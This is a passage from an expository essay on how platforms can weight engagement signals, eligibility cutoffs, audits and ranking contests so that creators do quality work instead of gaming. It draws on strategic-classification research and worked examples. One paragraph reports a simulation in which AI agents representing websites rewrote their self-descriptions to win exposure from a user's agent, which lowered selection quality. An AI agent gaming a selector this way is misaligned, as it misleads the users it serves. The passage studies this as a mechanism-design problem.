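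Complaints are better to penalise, because a creator can't reduce them as easily without giving up the trick that causes them. They don't fit Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, which assumes that raising a signal never lowers the score and that effort never lowers a signal. Subtracting complaints from the score breaks the first assumption. Counting the absence of complaints as a signal breaks the second, because gaming lowers that signal.

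Suppose an hour of quality brings a creator 1 click and no complaints, while an hour of gaming brings 3 clicks and 1 complaint. If each click adds 1 to the score and each complaint subtracts p, an hour of quality scores 1 and an hour of gaming scores 3 − p. Quality is a best response when p is at least 2. The duality argument still gives this penalty, since it doesn't require yields to be positive. The other half of the proof needs more care, because using spare effort may no longer raise the score.

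The rarer complaints are, the larger the penalty has to be. If an hour of gaming draws only 0.01 complaints, p must be at least 200. This helps explain some odd-looking weights at X, formerly Twitter. PPC Land reports that the site's published ranking code gives negative weights to predicted blocking, muting, reporting and clicks on "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute had already noted a high weight on predicted negative feedback in a formula that Twitter published earlier. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of X's code, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a report −234, partly because the weights compensate for how rare some actions are.

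According to the same post, these weights multiply the predicted chance that a viewer will report a post, not the number of reports it has received. The penalty therefore deters gaming only to the extent that X's model predicts those reports. If predicted reports rise by half as much as actual ones, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

In the calculation above, no penalty is too high, because quality never draws complaints. In practice it sometimes does, for example when a creator reports accurately on a divisive subject. If an hour of quality draws 0.1 complaints, the penalty has to be between about 2.2 and 10, since above 10 the creator does better to publish nothing. This range shrinks to nothing when quality draws a third as many complaints per hour as gaming. At half as many, twenty minutes of gaming bring as many clicks as an hour of quality and fewer complaints,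 so no penalty can make quality the better choice.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a creator has a fixed number of hours, and moving an hour from one activity to another always has the same cost. A small advantage in score is therefore enough to decide how creators spend all their hours. Efthymiou and colleagues show that this constant cost matters. In their model, people whose costs are proportional to effort put all of it into the one feature with the best return. If each further unit of effort costs more than the last, they spread their effort over every feature that brings a return.

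If effort e on an activity costs e²/2, as in the one-signal example, the creator's effort on each activity is proportional to its score per unit of effort. In the table with research, thumbnails and padding, a creator facing equal weights divides effort 4 : 3 : 3, so research gets 40% of the total. If only clicks count, the split is 2 : 3 : 0 and research still gets 40%. Research always scores two thirds of what the two tricks score together, so no choice of weights raises its share, and changing them only shifts the gaming between thumbnails and padding.

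Under the same costs, a penalty of 2 per complaint leaves the creator doing as much gaming as quality, and the gaming stops only at a penalty of 3. Real creators are probably somewhere in between. Their hours are limited, but the first ten minutes on a misleading thumbnail are likely to achieve far more than the fourth hour, so even a well-weighted score will probably leave some gaming.

The designer also has to know the yields. Suppose that creators get better at misleading thumbnails while everything else in the table stays the same:

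| Clicks from an hour of thumbnails | Hours of tricks that replace an hour of research | Ratios of click weight to watch-time weight that work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.5 to 2 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 1.07 | 0.5 to 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.5 only |
| 7 | 0.95 | none |

Equal weights on clicks and watch time work until thumbnails yield more than 4 clicks. Giving clicks half the weight of watch time works up to 6 clicks, but that rule would fail if padding became slightly more effective. Learning the yields is a causal problem because the platform has to find out how each activity affects the signals and enjoyment. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) cites a proof that designing rules that reward improvement and discourage gaming is as hard as working out the underlying causes.

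As Dütting and colleagues explain, the economist Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that a linear contract gives the best worst-case guarantee when an employer knows only some of a worker's options. Carroll's contract is linear in that it pays the worker a fixed share of the employer's own gain. The equivalent for a platform would be a fixed share of true enjoyment, which it can't observe. A weighted sum of clicks and watch time is linear in a different sense and has no such guarantee. One unforeseen trick, such as outrage, defeats it whatever the weights.

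Creators also have to understand the rule and the yields. In one case that Efthymiou and colleagues solve, people who are unsure put more effort into features with a high expected reward and less into those whose reward is uncertain. If the reward for research is less predictable than the reward for a thumbnail, uncertainty will push creators toward the thumbnail. Kleinberg and Raghavan also leave out rivals, whose scores can affect how much effort is worthwhile.

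### Creators with different talents

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that all creators have the same yields. *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* (Alon, Dobson and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. Its example has two kinds of student, whom we can replace with two creators, Ana, who is good at padding, and Ben, who is good at misleading thumbnails. The example also varies a number, p.

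| One hour of | Clicks | Watch time |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's quality work | 4 | p |
| Ana's padding | 0 | 9 |
| Ben's quality work | p | 4 |
| Ben's thumbnails | 9 | 0 |

Either creator would be easy to deal with alone. The platform could rank Ana by clicks and Ben by watch time. If one rule has to serve for both, the answer depends on p:

- At p = 6, equal weights work, because quality scores 10 and gaming scores 9.
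- At p = 4, no linear score works. Ana requires the weight on clicks to be at least 1.25 times the weight on watch time, and Ben requires the reverse. But the platform can score each video by whichever of its two signals is lower. Quality work then scores 4, and time spent on a trick only lowers the score.
- At p = 1, no allowed score works. An hour of quality work gives Ana 4 clicks and 1 unit of watch time. If she spends half the hour on padding, she gets 2 and 5, which beats Ben's honest result of 1 and 4 on both signals. To keep Ana honest, the platform has to score her honest result at least as high as her padded one, and therefore above Ben's honest result. By the same reasoning, it has to score Ben's honest result above Ana's.

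Alon and colleagues prove that circles like this are the only obstacle. In such a circle, each creator can match the next one's honest results by gaming, and at least one can do better on every signal. If the platform can choose acceptable plans for each type of creator that avoid these circles, some allowed score keeps every type honest. So nonlinear scores, which never help with a single type of creator, can help with several. They construct cases with any number of types in which a linear score keeps only one type honest while a nonlinear score keeps them all honest.

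A platform could also use different weights for creators it can tell apart, such as musicians and news channels. But Alon and colleagues require a single rule for all creators on grounds of fairness, and creators might relabel their content to get better weights.

When no rule works for everyone, the designer may want one that keeps as many creators honest as possible. Finding such a rule is NP-hard for nonlinear scores, even with two signals. For linear scores, Alon and colleagues give an algorithm that is fast when the number of signals is small and fixed. Its running time grows exponentially with that number, though, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in X's score.

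Differences in creators' starting points are easier to handle than differences in talent. In *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020) study people who start with different features but need the same effort to make a given change. If true quality is a weighted sum of features, only some of which are visible, the best linear score weights each visible feature in proportion to its contribution to true quality. The designer doesn't need to know how starting points are distributed, because a linear score rewards a given improvement equally from any of them. A pass-or-fail rule rewards improvement only for people close enough to the threshold to cross it.

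## Eligibility thresholds, penalties and repeated review

Many of the rewards that matter most to creators are pass or fail. A platform accepts or rejects a channel for revenue sharing, decides whether a video is eligible for recommendation, and may demote an account that falls below a standard. Researchers have studied such rules mainly for lenders, schools and employers, who accept or reject applicants based on features the applicants can change. Their papers are about classification, not content, so applying their results to creators is an inference.

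### How a cutoff changes the incentive

Unlike a linear score, a cutoff motivates only people close enough to cross it. In Haghtalab and colleagues' model, acceptance is worth 1 and each unit of movement reduces a person's utility by c, so nobody will move further than 1/c. People more than 1/c below the cutoff therefore stay where they are, as do people already above it. Everyone in between moves exactly to the cutoff.

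For creators within reach of it, a cutoff can be a much stronger incentive than a payment per hour of watch time. Suppose quality work costs a creator $1 for every hour of watch time it adds. The creator won't do that work for 50 cents an hour, but may add as many as 1,000 hours to win a $1,000 prize for crossing the cutoff.

The best requirement also depends on where people start. In an example from Haghtalab and colleagues, quality depends equally on three features, two of which are visible. Everyone starts at the same level on one visible feature, while levels of the other vary widely. The best linear score weights the two equally, but a cutoff on their sum motivates only the few people near it. A cutoff on the first feature alone, set just within reach, leads everyone to improve. If people will move at most a tenth of the distance from the middle of the range to its end, the cutoff on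 the sum produces at most a twentieth as much improvement as the cutoff on the single feature. A platform might therefore get more improvement from a requirement that nearly all creators narrowly miss, such as listing sources, than from a cutoff on a combined score that few are close to.

*On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) also considers gaming. In its linear model, a bank knows the true standard for a good loan, which is a weighted sum of features, and applicants get accepted by whichever action takes the least effort. The outcome depends on which feature has the highest weight relative to the effort needed to raise it. The bank can use the true standard as its cutoff if applicants raise that feature by really improving, but if they raise it by gaming, everyone who responds to that cutoff games.

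The bank can then raise the cutoff by the most that anyone would be willing to add to their score by gaming. This lets in exactly the people who were good risks from the start, but nobody improves, and good borrowers between the old and new cutoffs have to game to get their loans. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) shows that, with a single feature, the best cutoff is lower than this when responding to it actually improves people, but still higher than if nobody responded.

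A single cutoff is often the best possible rule. According to *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025), this can remain true when people can partly mimic compliance, but some cases require two cutoffs, so a higher signal does not always help. A platform uses a two-cutoff rule of this kind when it treats an implausibly high click rate as suspicious.

### Why people just below the line tend to game

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who each have a score and are either qualified or unqualified. After a firm announces a cutoff for acceptance, each person can manipulate, improve or do nothing. Manipulation and improvement both raise the score by a random amount. Improvement takes more effort, but it tends to raise the score further and also makes an unqualified person qualified. People choose the option with the highest chance of acceptance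 minus the effort it takes. Manipulation is risky because the score may still fall below the cutoff, not because the person may get caught.

The equilibrium takes one of three forms, depending on the cost of improving. Suppose, for example, that acceptance is worth 1, manipulation costs 0.1 and adds 0 to 20 points, with every amount equally likely, and improvement adds 10 to 25.

| Cost of improving | Games if short by | Improves if short by | Does nothing if short by |
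|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.3) | under 4 points | 4 to 20.5 | over 20.5 |
| Moderate (0.5) | under 8, or 16 to 18 | 8 to 16 | over 18 |
| High (0.7) | under 18 | never | over 18 |

People just below the cutoff manipulate in all three cases. Someone two points short has a 90% chance of getting in by manipulating and is certain to get in by improving. In the low-cost case, improving takes 0.2 more effort, which is more than the extra 10 percentage points are worth. When improvement is certain to succeed, manipulation is the better choice if its chance of failing is smaller than the extra effort that improving takes. In the moderate-cost case, people 16 to 18 points short also manipulate, because neither action is likely to work and manipulation takes less effort.

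Moving the cutoff shifts these ranges up or down the scale without changing their widths, so it changes who manipulates. Under the paper's assumptions, a firm that anticipates manipulation sets a higher cutoff than one that doesn't. Fewer unqualified people then manipulate, because they are too far below the cutoff, while more qualified people do. If improving takes little enough effort to be worthwhile, more people in both groups improve.

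Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also simulate these responses using American credit-score data, setting the cost of manipulation at 0.2 and of improvement at 0.3. Unqualified people improved more when the firm anticipated manipulation. They also manipulated less, except when fewer than about a quarter of the group were qualified to begin with. The model generates the responses, so the simulation doesn't test whether people behave this way.

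The benefit of a higher cutoff also depends on who applies. If most applicants are unqualified and some of the paper's assumptions fail, the cutoff needed to keep manipulators out can be too high for many people to reach by improving, which reduces the total amount of improvement. An open platform with many weak channels could have this problem.

### The chance of being caught

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models a firm that can inspect applicants as well as set the cutoff. If a fake is detected with probability p, and being caught brings a total loss of L, including the lost acceptance and any further penalty, then gaming carries an expected loss of pL on top of its usual effort. People game if the sum of that effort and pL is less than both the effort of qualifying honestly and the value of acceptance.

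In a hypothetical case, a creator needs 400 more hours of watch time to qualify for revenue sharing, which is worth $1,000 to them. Each added hour costs $1 through quality work or 20 cents through fake views. A creator caught gaming loses the $1,000 and $500 of existing business, so the loss L is $1,500. Quality work costs $400 in total, while gaming has an expected cost of $80 plus $1,500p, where p is the chance of being caught. Gaming is cheaper if p is below about 21%.

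The best choice for creators at other distances from the cutoff is:

| Hours short | 10% chance of being caught | 25% chance | 55% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | improve | improve | improve |
| 400 | game | improve | improve |
| 800 | game | game | improve |
| 1,200 | game | game | give up |

In the revenue-sharing example, with a fixed 10% chance of being caught, creators less than about 188 hours short of the cutoff improve and those further away game, because gaming saves them more the further away they are. The pattern is reversed in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, where each action has a fixed cost and manipulation is less likely to succeed the further someone is from the cutoff. Real creators probably face both risks, so a platform can't assume that most gaming happens just below the cutoff.

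The creator who is 1,200 hours short never improves, because revenue sharing isn't worth the quality work it would take to qualify. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that deterrence pushes such people out instead of getting them to improve.

Only the product of p and L affects the decision to game. For the creator who is 400 hours short, a 10% chance of losing $3,750 deters gaming as much as a 25% chance of losing $1,500. But an honest creator whom the platform wrongly accuses loses much more under the first policy. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers the reverse.

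Penalties also do less to deter creators with new channels, because they have little to lose. When people differ in how much they can lose, a uniform inspection rate first deters those with the most to lose. If inspection is costly, the best rate generally leaves some gaming undeterred. On a platform, the remaining gaming would come mostly from people who can easily start again under another name.

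In the model, the chance of detection is assumed to depend on which features someone fakes, but not on how much they fake them. If larger fakes are easier to detect, people may spread their gaming over several signals. The model also fits fake views better than padding or misleading titles, because a platform can more easily prove that a view is fake than that a video is too long.

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) finds that the best inspection policy is simple when everyone above a cutoff gets the reward, as with revenue sharing. Finding a good policy is much harder when only the top few get the reward, as with places in a recommendation list.

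### Which requirements cause quality

A platform also has to decide what the cutoff should measure. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the example of an employer who favours applicants with many contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, the employer's preference encourages improvement. If contributing is only a sign of existing skill, applicants will contribute more without becoming better programmers. The employer's past data may look the same in both cases.

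A platform faces the same question if it finds that frequent posters have more satisfied viewers. Practice may make creators better, or successful creators may have the means to post more often. Requiring creators to post often to qualify for revenue sharing would raise quality only if practice helps.

Miller and colleagues prove that designing for improvement requires this kind of causal knowledge. Suppose a procedure could always find a rule that encourages improvement, or report that none exists. It could then determine which of two directly linked variables causes the other. The test treats one variable as the outcome and supposes that people can feasibly change only the other. If the procedure finds a rule, the variable people can change is the cause; otherwise, it is the effect. Repeating this for every linked pair would reveal the direction of every link, which generally cannot be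 learned from past data alone. The proof assumes that some change to a cause can always raise its effect on average.

A requirement can improve quality even if it measures something that doesn't cause quality. In another of their examples, a rule rewards only a consequence of quality, but people still improve because raising both together takes less effort than raising the consequence alone. Similarly, subscribers don't make videos better, but a subscriber requirement could encourage better videos if making them is the easiest way to win subscribers. The requirement stops working once fake subscribers are cheap enough.

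Miller and colleagues stress that good design is possible despite their result, and a designer can learn about causes by experimenting. In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) get around the result in a linear setting by letting the decision-maker try a sequence of rules and observe how people respond.

Ahmadi and colleagues give a simple procedure for a designer with a list of alternative criteria, any one of which is enough for acceptance. The designer starts by allowing all of them and checks whether a sample of accepted people are truly qualified. If anyone met a criterion without becoming qualified, the designer drops that criterion and draws a new sample, since people may now switch to a different one. The procedure ends when everyone in a sample is qualified.

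With twenty criteria, the designer needs samples of about 120 people each, and at most about 2,400 people in total. With 95% probability, the final rule then accepts unqualified people in at most 5% of cases. Its share of truly qualified acceptances is also within 5 percentage points of the best that any selection of these criteria could achieve without accepting any gamers. A platform would need a reliable check of true quality for those samples, which could be expensive. If the designer allows a fixed number of gamers in exchange for more qualified people, finding the best selection of criteria becomes NP-hard.

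### Reviewing creators repeatedly

Repeated reviews with rising requirements can favour quality because skill carries over from one review to the next, while someone who games may have to start again each time. Suppose a platform requires 1 unit of quality or gaming at the first review, 2 at the second, 3 at the third and 4 from then on. Suppose also that a creator keeps 90% of their quality between reviews but none of the effect of gaming.

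Meeting the first four requirements through quality takes 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 units of work, and each later review takes 0.4. Gaming takes 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, and 4 for each later review. If a unit of gaming takes a fifth as much effort as a unit of quality work, gaming requires less total effort through the first ten reviews, and quality requires less from the eleventh onward. A creator who looks only one review ahead will always choose gaming.

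Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) analyse a richer version with several levels in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*. At each level, a classifier promotes people, demotes them, or leaves them where they are if the evidence is unclear. Rewards rise with the level, and skills fade without further work. The paper compares someone who only improves their skills with someone who only games the classifier. Both consider only the current review when choosing their effort.

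A person who never games the classifier spends most of the time near the top level, if the levels are close enough together to keep that person working to improve. A person who never improves hovers around the highest level at which gaming is still worthwhile for someone with no real skill. Never gaming brings a higher long-term payoff if the steps between levels are small enough, but no step is small enough if gaming is far easier than improving or the rewards are very large. More confident classifiers make it easier to set steps that are small enough.

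In the main simulations, a unit of improvement cost 0.80, a unit of gaming cost 0.75, and people kept 90% of their skill between reviews. Adding more levels below a fixed top requirement increased the advantage of never gaming. People who mixed the two did best when they mostly improved. Those who improved at more than about 40% of reviews settled at the top level, but improving at fewer than 30% could be counterproductive. A little improvement also made the classifiers less accurate at first, because it helped people reach more levels where they could game the requirements. In a further simulation, an algorithm that planned ahead and could combine the two sometimes chose more improvement than gaming, especially when the levels were close together.

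The main simulations are weak evidence about tricks that take a fifth of the effort that improvement does, because improvement in them takes only about 7% more effort than gaming. The theorems also don't cover people who plan ahead. Gaming may have lasting benefits for creators, which would reduce the advantage of quality, since subscribers won with a misleading title still count at the next review.

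Splitting one review into stages can help people game it. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (2023) shows that someone who takes tests one after another can sometimes pass with less manipulation than if they had to pass them all at once, because they don't have to keep meeting a test's requirements after passing it. For example, a creator could pad videos to pass a watch-time review, then remove the padding before a review of viewer satisfaction. A platform can prevent this by checking both requirements on the same videos at the same time.

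## Creators competing for recommendations

Any number of channels can qualify for revenue sharing, but only one video can take the top place in a viewer's feed, so a creator's best response depends on what rivals make as well as on the ranking rule. Immorlica and colleagues analyse a game with this rivalry in which viewers can also leave. The risk of losing viewers gives creators a reason to do quality work even when gaming raises the score for less effort. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, where nobody leaves, no weighting of the signals could induce quality work in that situation.

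### The rules of the game

As before, the platform recommends the highest-scoring video that the viewer would accept, and every creator's effort reduces their own payoff. Creators choose q and g at the same time, the platform breaks ties at random, and the winner's reward is 1. A viewer who gets zero enjoyment from a video would be equally well off doing something else.

Creators know the ranking rule and how tolerance varies among viewers, but not which viewer will arrive next. The platform knows that viewer's tolerance and can tell which videos they would reject. A real platform might estimate this from predicted clicks.

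The general form of the game allows formulas other than the straight-line ones in the earlier examples. Its main assumption is that the same effort raises engagement more when spent on gaming than on quality. Immorlica and colleagues compare three rules: engagement ranking, quality ranking (an ideal benchmark), and random ranking, which picks by chance among the videos the viewer would accept.

### Why quality and gaming rise together

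In the linear version, engagement is q + g and enjoyment is q − g/t + u0. If a video has some quality and the viewer's enjoyment would be above zero, the creator can save effort by replacing a unit of quality with a unit of gaming, which leaves engagement the same. Each replacement lowers enjoyment, and the creator continues until enjoyment reaches zero or no quality is left to replace.

At zero enjoyment, any further gaming would drive the viewer away unless the creator also added quality. Each extra unit of gaming takes 1/t units of quality to make up for it. A unit of quality therefore makes room for t units of gaming, and engagement rises by 1 + t in total. The least quality that a given amount of gaming requires is

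q = max(0, g/t − u0)

A creator who wants to win this viewer has no reason to make a video off this line, because a video on it would get the same engagement for less effort. Along the line, a video with more gaming has at least as much quality.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds in every equilibrium if all viewers have the same tolerance and gaming takes some effort. They describe quality and gaming as complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile. In the single-creator model, a stronger reward also raised both, but only because it rewarded both. Here, a well-researched documentary can carry a more misleading thumbnail than a careless documentary can, since viewers will put up with more gaming to see it.

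### Two creators and one kind of viewer

Suppose there are two creators, gaming is free, and t and u0 both equal 1. The cost of a video is then q, and enjoyment is q − g + 1.

Under engagement ranking, each creator games up to the limit, so g = q + 1, engagement is 2q + 1, and the higher-quality video wins. In the earlier spare-hour example, two creators could settle on the same video because they were going to spend the hour anyway. Here they can save the effort, so no fixed choice is stable. If both chose the same q below 1, either could add a little quality and win every time. If both chose q = 1, each would put in 1 unit of effort to win half the time, and would do better to put in none.

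In the symmetric equilibrium, each creator picks q at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Against a rival who does this, a video of quality q wins with probability q and takes effort q, so every choice breaks even. The model can apply even if creators don't deliberately randomize. Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, interpret random choices in a similar game as experiments over many short cycles of attention.

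The better of two such videos has an average quality of 2/3. Under quality ranking, creators compete in the same way but without gaming, so the average is again 2/3. Under random ranking, a video made with no effort has the same chance of being recommended as any other, so no creator makes an effort.

| Ranking rule | Quality of the video watched | Gaming in it | Engagement | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
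| Engagement | 2/3 | 5/3 | 7/3 | 0 |
| Quality | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Engagement ranking gives the viewer as much quality as the ideal rule, but gaming cancels all the enjoyment. The two rules produce equal quality only because gaming takes no effort. If it did, engagement ranking would produce less. The finding that creators don't game under quality ranking also needs a small assumption, because a creator who gains nothing from effortless gaming is indifferent to doing it. Assuming that gaming takes even slight effort would be enough to rule it out.

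The table leaves out the creators' effort. Under either of the first two rules, each creator spends 1/2 on average, so their combined effort equals the value of the prize on average, and nobody watches the loser's work. If a unit of effort counts as much as a unit of one viewer's enjoyment, quality ranking has a net value of 5/3 − 1 = 2/3, which is less than the 1 from random ranking. If two or more viewers enjoy the same video and the prize is unchanged, quality ranking is again better than random ranking. Engagement ranking is last for any number of viewers.

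### When random ranking is better for viewers

Immorlica and colleagues prove that random ranking leaves viewers better off than engagement ranking in the linear model with any number of creators, provided that all viewers have the same tolerance, gaming takes less effort than quality, and u0 is above zero. If gaming takes some effort, a few videos stop short of the viewer's limit and leave some enjoyment, though perhaps very little. With γ = 0.2 and everything else as in the table, average enjoyment under engagement ranking is about 0.013. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a platform using engagement ranking might lose viewers to competitors in the long run.

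The requirement that u0 be positive matters because random and engagement ranking both give viewers zero enjoyment if they get nothing from content made with no effort, or would rather not watch it. Suppose u0 is −0.5 and there are two creators. Under random ranking, each does exactly 0.5 units of quality work, because less would make the video unacceptable and more would bring no extra recommendations. The viewer gets zero enjoyment, the same as under engagement ranking, while quality ranking gives about 0.21.

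The kind of content probably determines which case applies. A holiday clip can be pleasant without any work behind it, but an unresearched news report is worth little. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* describes content of the second kind, where quality is ability multiplied by effort. Watching takes attention that viewers could use elsewhere, so effortless content leaves them worse off. For such content, the theorem is no reason to prefer random ranking.

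### Viewers with different tolerance

A mixed audience changes the contest because creators have to decide which viewers to aim for. Suppose half of viewers have a tolerance of 1 and half a tolerance of 2, and gaming still takes no effort. A video with as much gaming as the more tolerant viewers will accept drives the others away.

In the equilibrium that Immorlica and colleagues derive for cases like this, each creator is equally likely to aim at either group. A video for the less tolerant group has a quality between 0 and 1/2, and one for the tolerant group between 0 and 1/4. The average quality that viewers watch falls from 0.67 to about 0.20, counting a visit with nothing acceptable as zero. Less tolerant viewers find nothing acceptable a quarter of the time, when both creators have aimed at the other group. Each creator's average profit rises to 1/4, because a rival who aims at one group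 leaves the other open.

The average quality watched falls further with more groups. With N groups whose tolerances are far enough apart, no creator in this equilibrium puts more than 1/N into quality, so the average is at most 1/N. Under quality ranking the average is still 2/3, because a video without gaming suits everyone. With ten groups, creators don't aim at the three most tolerant ones, who will accept videos made for the others.

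Because of this loss of quality, engagement ranking can produce less engagement than quality ranking. This doesn't happen when all viewers have the same tolerance, as in the table, where engagement ranking yields 7/3 and quality ranking 2/3. Nor does it happen in the mixed audience with tolerances of 1 and 2, where the figures are about 1.70 and 0.67. But if the tolerances are 0.1 and 0.65, viewers accept so little gaming that engagement ranking yields only about 0.54, while quality ranking still yields 0.67. Immorlica and colleagues prove that such cases exist when there are many groups, and their numerical estimates suggest that two groups are enough. They conclude that even a platform that only wants engagement might gain from ranking by a noisy estimate of quality based on sparse viewer feedback.

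In a second example, Immorlica and colleagues show that a mixed audience can also reverse the result about random ranking. The example adapts Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model of addictive content. Creators can lengthen a viewing session by adding substance (quality) or by making the content hard to stop watching (gaming). The equations are nearly the same as before, except that enjoyment is also multiplied by the viewer's tolerance. Viewers who get more out of each minute of substance tolerate more gaming and also gain more from quality.

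Suppose one viewer has a tolerance for gaming of 0.001 and another has a tolerance of 0.01. These are close enough that creators nearly always try to keep both viewers, so they hardly game at all and compete on quality. The less tolerant viewer's enjoyment is still zero, since even a trace of gaming spoils a video for them. The other viewer's enjoyment is about 1.5 by the original formula, so the average is 0.75, below the 1 that random ranking gives. But if enjoyment is multiplied by tolerance, the less tolerant viewer's loss barely counts, and the average is about 0.0075 under engagement ranking, compared with 0.0055 under random ranking. When tolerances are far enough apart, creators stop trying to please both viewers, and random ranking can be better again.

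So for mixed audiences, the comparison with random ranking depends on whether creators still want the least tolerant viewers and on how much weight those viewers' enjoyment gets.

Mixed audiences also weaken the prediction that quality and gaming rise together. When two groups of viewers have tolerances of 1 and 2, videos for the more tolerant group have more gaming (2 to 2.5 units, against 1 to 1.5) and, on average, half the quality of videos for the other group. Quality and gaming still rise together among videos for the same group, but across all videos their correlation is about −0.23. The general theorem guarantees only that they rise together within each group.

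### Whether viewers notice gaming in time

Creators in this game do quality work only because viewers would otherwise leave. This result depends on the simplifying assumption that viewers can judge a video before they watch it, but misleading thumbnails work because viewers can't. If viewers noticed gaming only afterwards and never held it against the creator, the way to win with the least effort would be to game the ranking and do no quality work.

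In *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity*, Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026) study what happens when telling good content from bad takes effort. Their model has no ranking rule. Creators make either good videos at a cost or poor ones for free, and earn the same for each view. Viewers can watch only a share σ of the m videos available, and either choose at random or make the effort to pick out the good ones. Over time, creators and viewers switch to whichever option is doing better.

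Viewers gain the most from being selective when there are just enough good videos to fill their time. The gain is then mσ(1 − σ) times the difference in enjoyment between a good and a poor video. If the effort of selecting outweighs this gain, viewers stop selecting and creators stop making good videos, whatever the starting point. Paying creators more per view doesn't help, because viewers who choose at random give good videos no extra views.

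When selecting is easy enough, a few selective viewers can keep many creators making good videos. In one of the simulated cases, there are 20 videos, viewers have time for half of them, a good video is worth 3 more than a poor one, and selecting lowers a viewer's payoff by 2. The formulas give an equilibrium in which 93% of creators make good videos and fewer than 4% of viewers are selective. But the collapsed state, in which hardly anyone is selective and hardly anyone makes good videos, is also stable, because neither group has a reason to change.

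Viewers may also judge a feed as a whole instead of each item. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, viewers scroll through an ordered feed and decide when to stop. The most profitable algorithm recommends some videos that are not worth the viewer's attention, because the exposure encourages their creators to work harder. The paper does not model gaming, but if viewers judged the whole feed in the game of Immorlica and colleagues, the limit on gaming would be looser. A creator could game so much that the viewer's enjoyment of the video fell below zero, and rely on other creators' good videos to keep the viewer scrolling.

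In *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to simulate a market of 100 websites, replaying real search requests. An agent acting for the user picked sites before any check of their content, by reading short profiles that the sites' own agents had written. Ten of the sites could revise their profiles, but no site could change its documents, so the ten could compete only on how they described themselves.

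Over 60 active days, the ten sites gained 48.6% more exposure, and the quality of the user agent's selections ended 1.25 points below its level with fixed profiles. The profiles hardly changed in the last 20 days, so the market had settled in this worse state. When the platform gave sites credit for documents that had proved useful on similar requests, and withheld opportunities from sites that had repeatedly failed to provide useful ones, selection quality rose above its original level and the ten sites kept most of their extra exposure. The experiment can't show whether sites would also have improved their documents, the response that matters most for creators.

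### More rivals and softer contests

More competition can lower the quality of the videos people watch. In the worked case with P creators, the viewer gets an average quality of P/(2P − 1) in the symmetric equilibrium, which is 0.67 with two creators, 0.60 with three and 0.53 with ten. Each additional rival makes a creator's effort more likely to go to waste, so creators more often put in very little. The average quality of all videos, watched or not, is 1/P. These figures are the same for engagement ranking and quality ranking as long as gaming takes no effort.

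The game also has asymmetric equilibria, in which some creators stay out. If two creators already compete as in the worked case, a third who makes a video of quality q beats both with probability q². Since q² is less than q for any q between 0 and 1, the third would lose money. Zhu and colleagues prove a more general result for contests on quality alone: if all creators have the same costs and the existing ones don't adjust, a newcomer can't profit in any contest that gives last place nothing and doesn't raise the existing prizes when someone joins. They consider this barrier useful because average quality would fall toward zero if creators kept arriving to share a fixed reward.

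Economists who study news have reached similar conclusions. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) reviews work showing that more competition does not necessarily improve quality, especially when outlets compete for attention instead of subscriptions. In one model it describes, by Akerlof and colleagues, new entrants take some of the attention that longer, deeper content needs, so shallow content can crowd out deeper content as entry gets cheaper.

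A platform can make competition less intense by rewarding more than one creator. Zhu and colleagues compare ways of dividing a fixed reward by rank. If each further unit of quality takes at least as much effort as the one before, average quality is highest when everyone except the last-placed creator gets an equal share. The best video tends to be better when the top creator gets the whole reward, although the proof requires a limit on how quickly the effort needed rises. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* analyses two closely related recommendation rules, one that always shows the best item and one that picks at random among all but the worst.

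Suppose three creators compete on quality and a video of quality q costs q². If the winner takes everything, average quality is 0.50 and the best video averages 0.75. If the top two share the reward equally, average quality rises to 0.56 and the best video's average falls to 0.67. But if the platform splits the reward by recommending the top two equally often, the quality viewers watch averages 0.62, compared with 0.75 when they see only the winner.

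Neither study includes gaming, and reducing its harm is another reason for a platform to soften the contest. Suppose two creators compete, γ is 0.2, and t and u0 are both 1. If the platform makes only a fifth of its recommendations by engagement and the rest at random, winning the ranked part is never worth enough for a creator to reach the viewer's limit. Average enjoyment is then about 0.47, compared with 0.013 under full engagement ranking. But neither creator does any quality work, and average enjoyment would be 1 if all recommendations were random.

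### Evidence from Twitter

Immorlica and colleagues used survey data from Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter to test the prediction that quality and gaming rise together. The 1,730 participants answered questions about the top ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed and in a chronological one. Immorlica and colleagues measured gaming by participants' ratings, from 0 to 4, of how angry each tweet's author seemed, and quality by the tweet's number of favourites, Twitter's former name for likes.

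The rank correlations between anger and favourites were:

| Feed | All tweets | Political | Not political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-ranked | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
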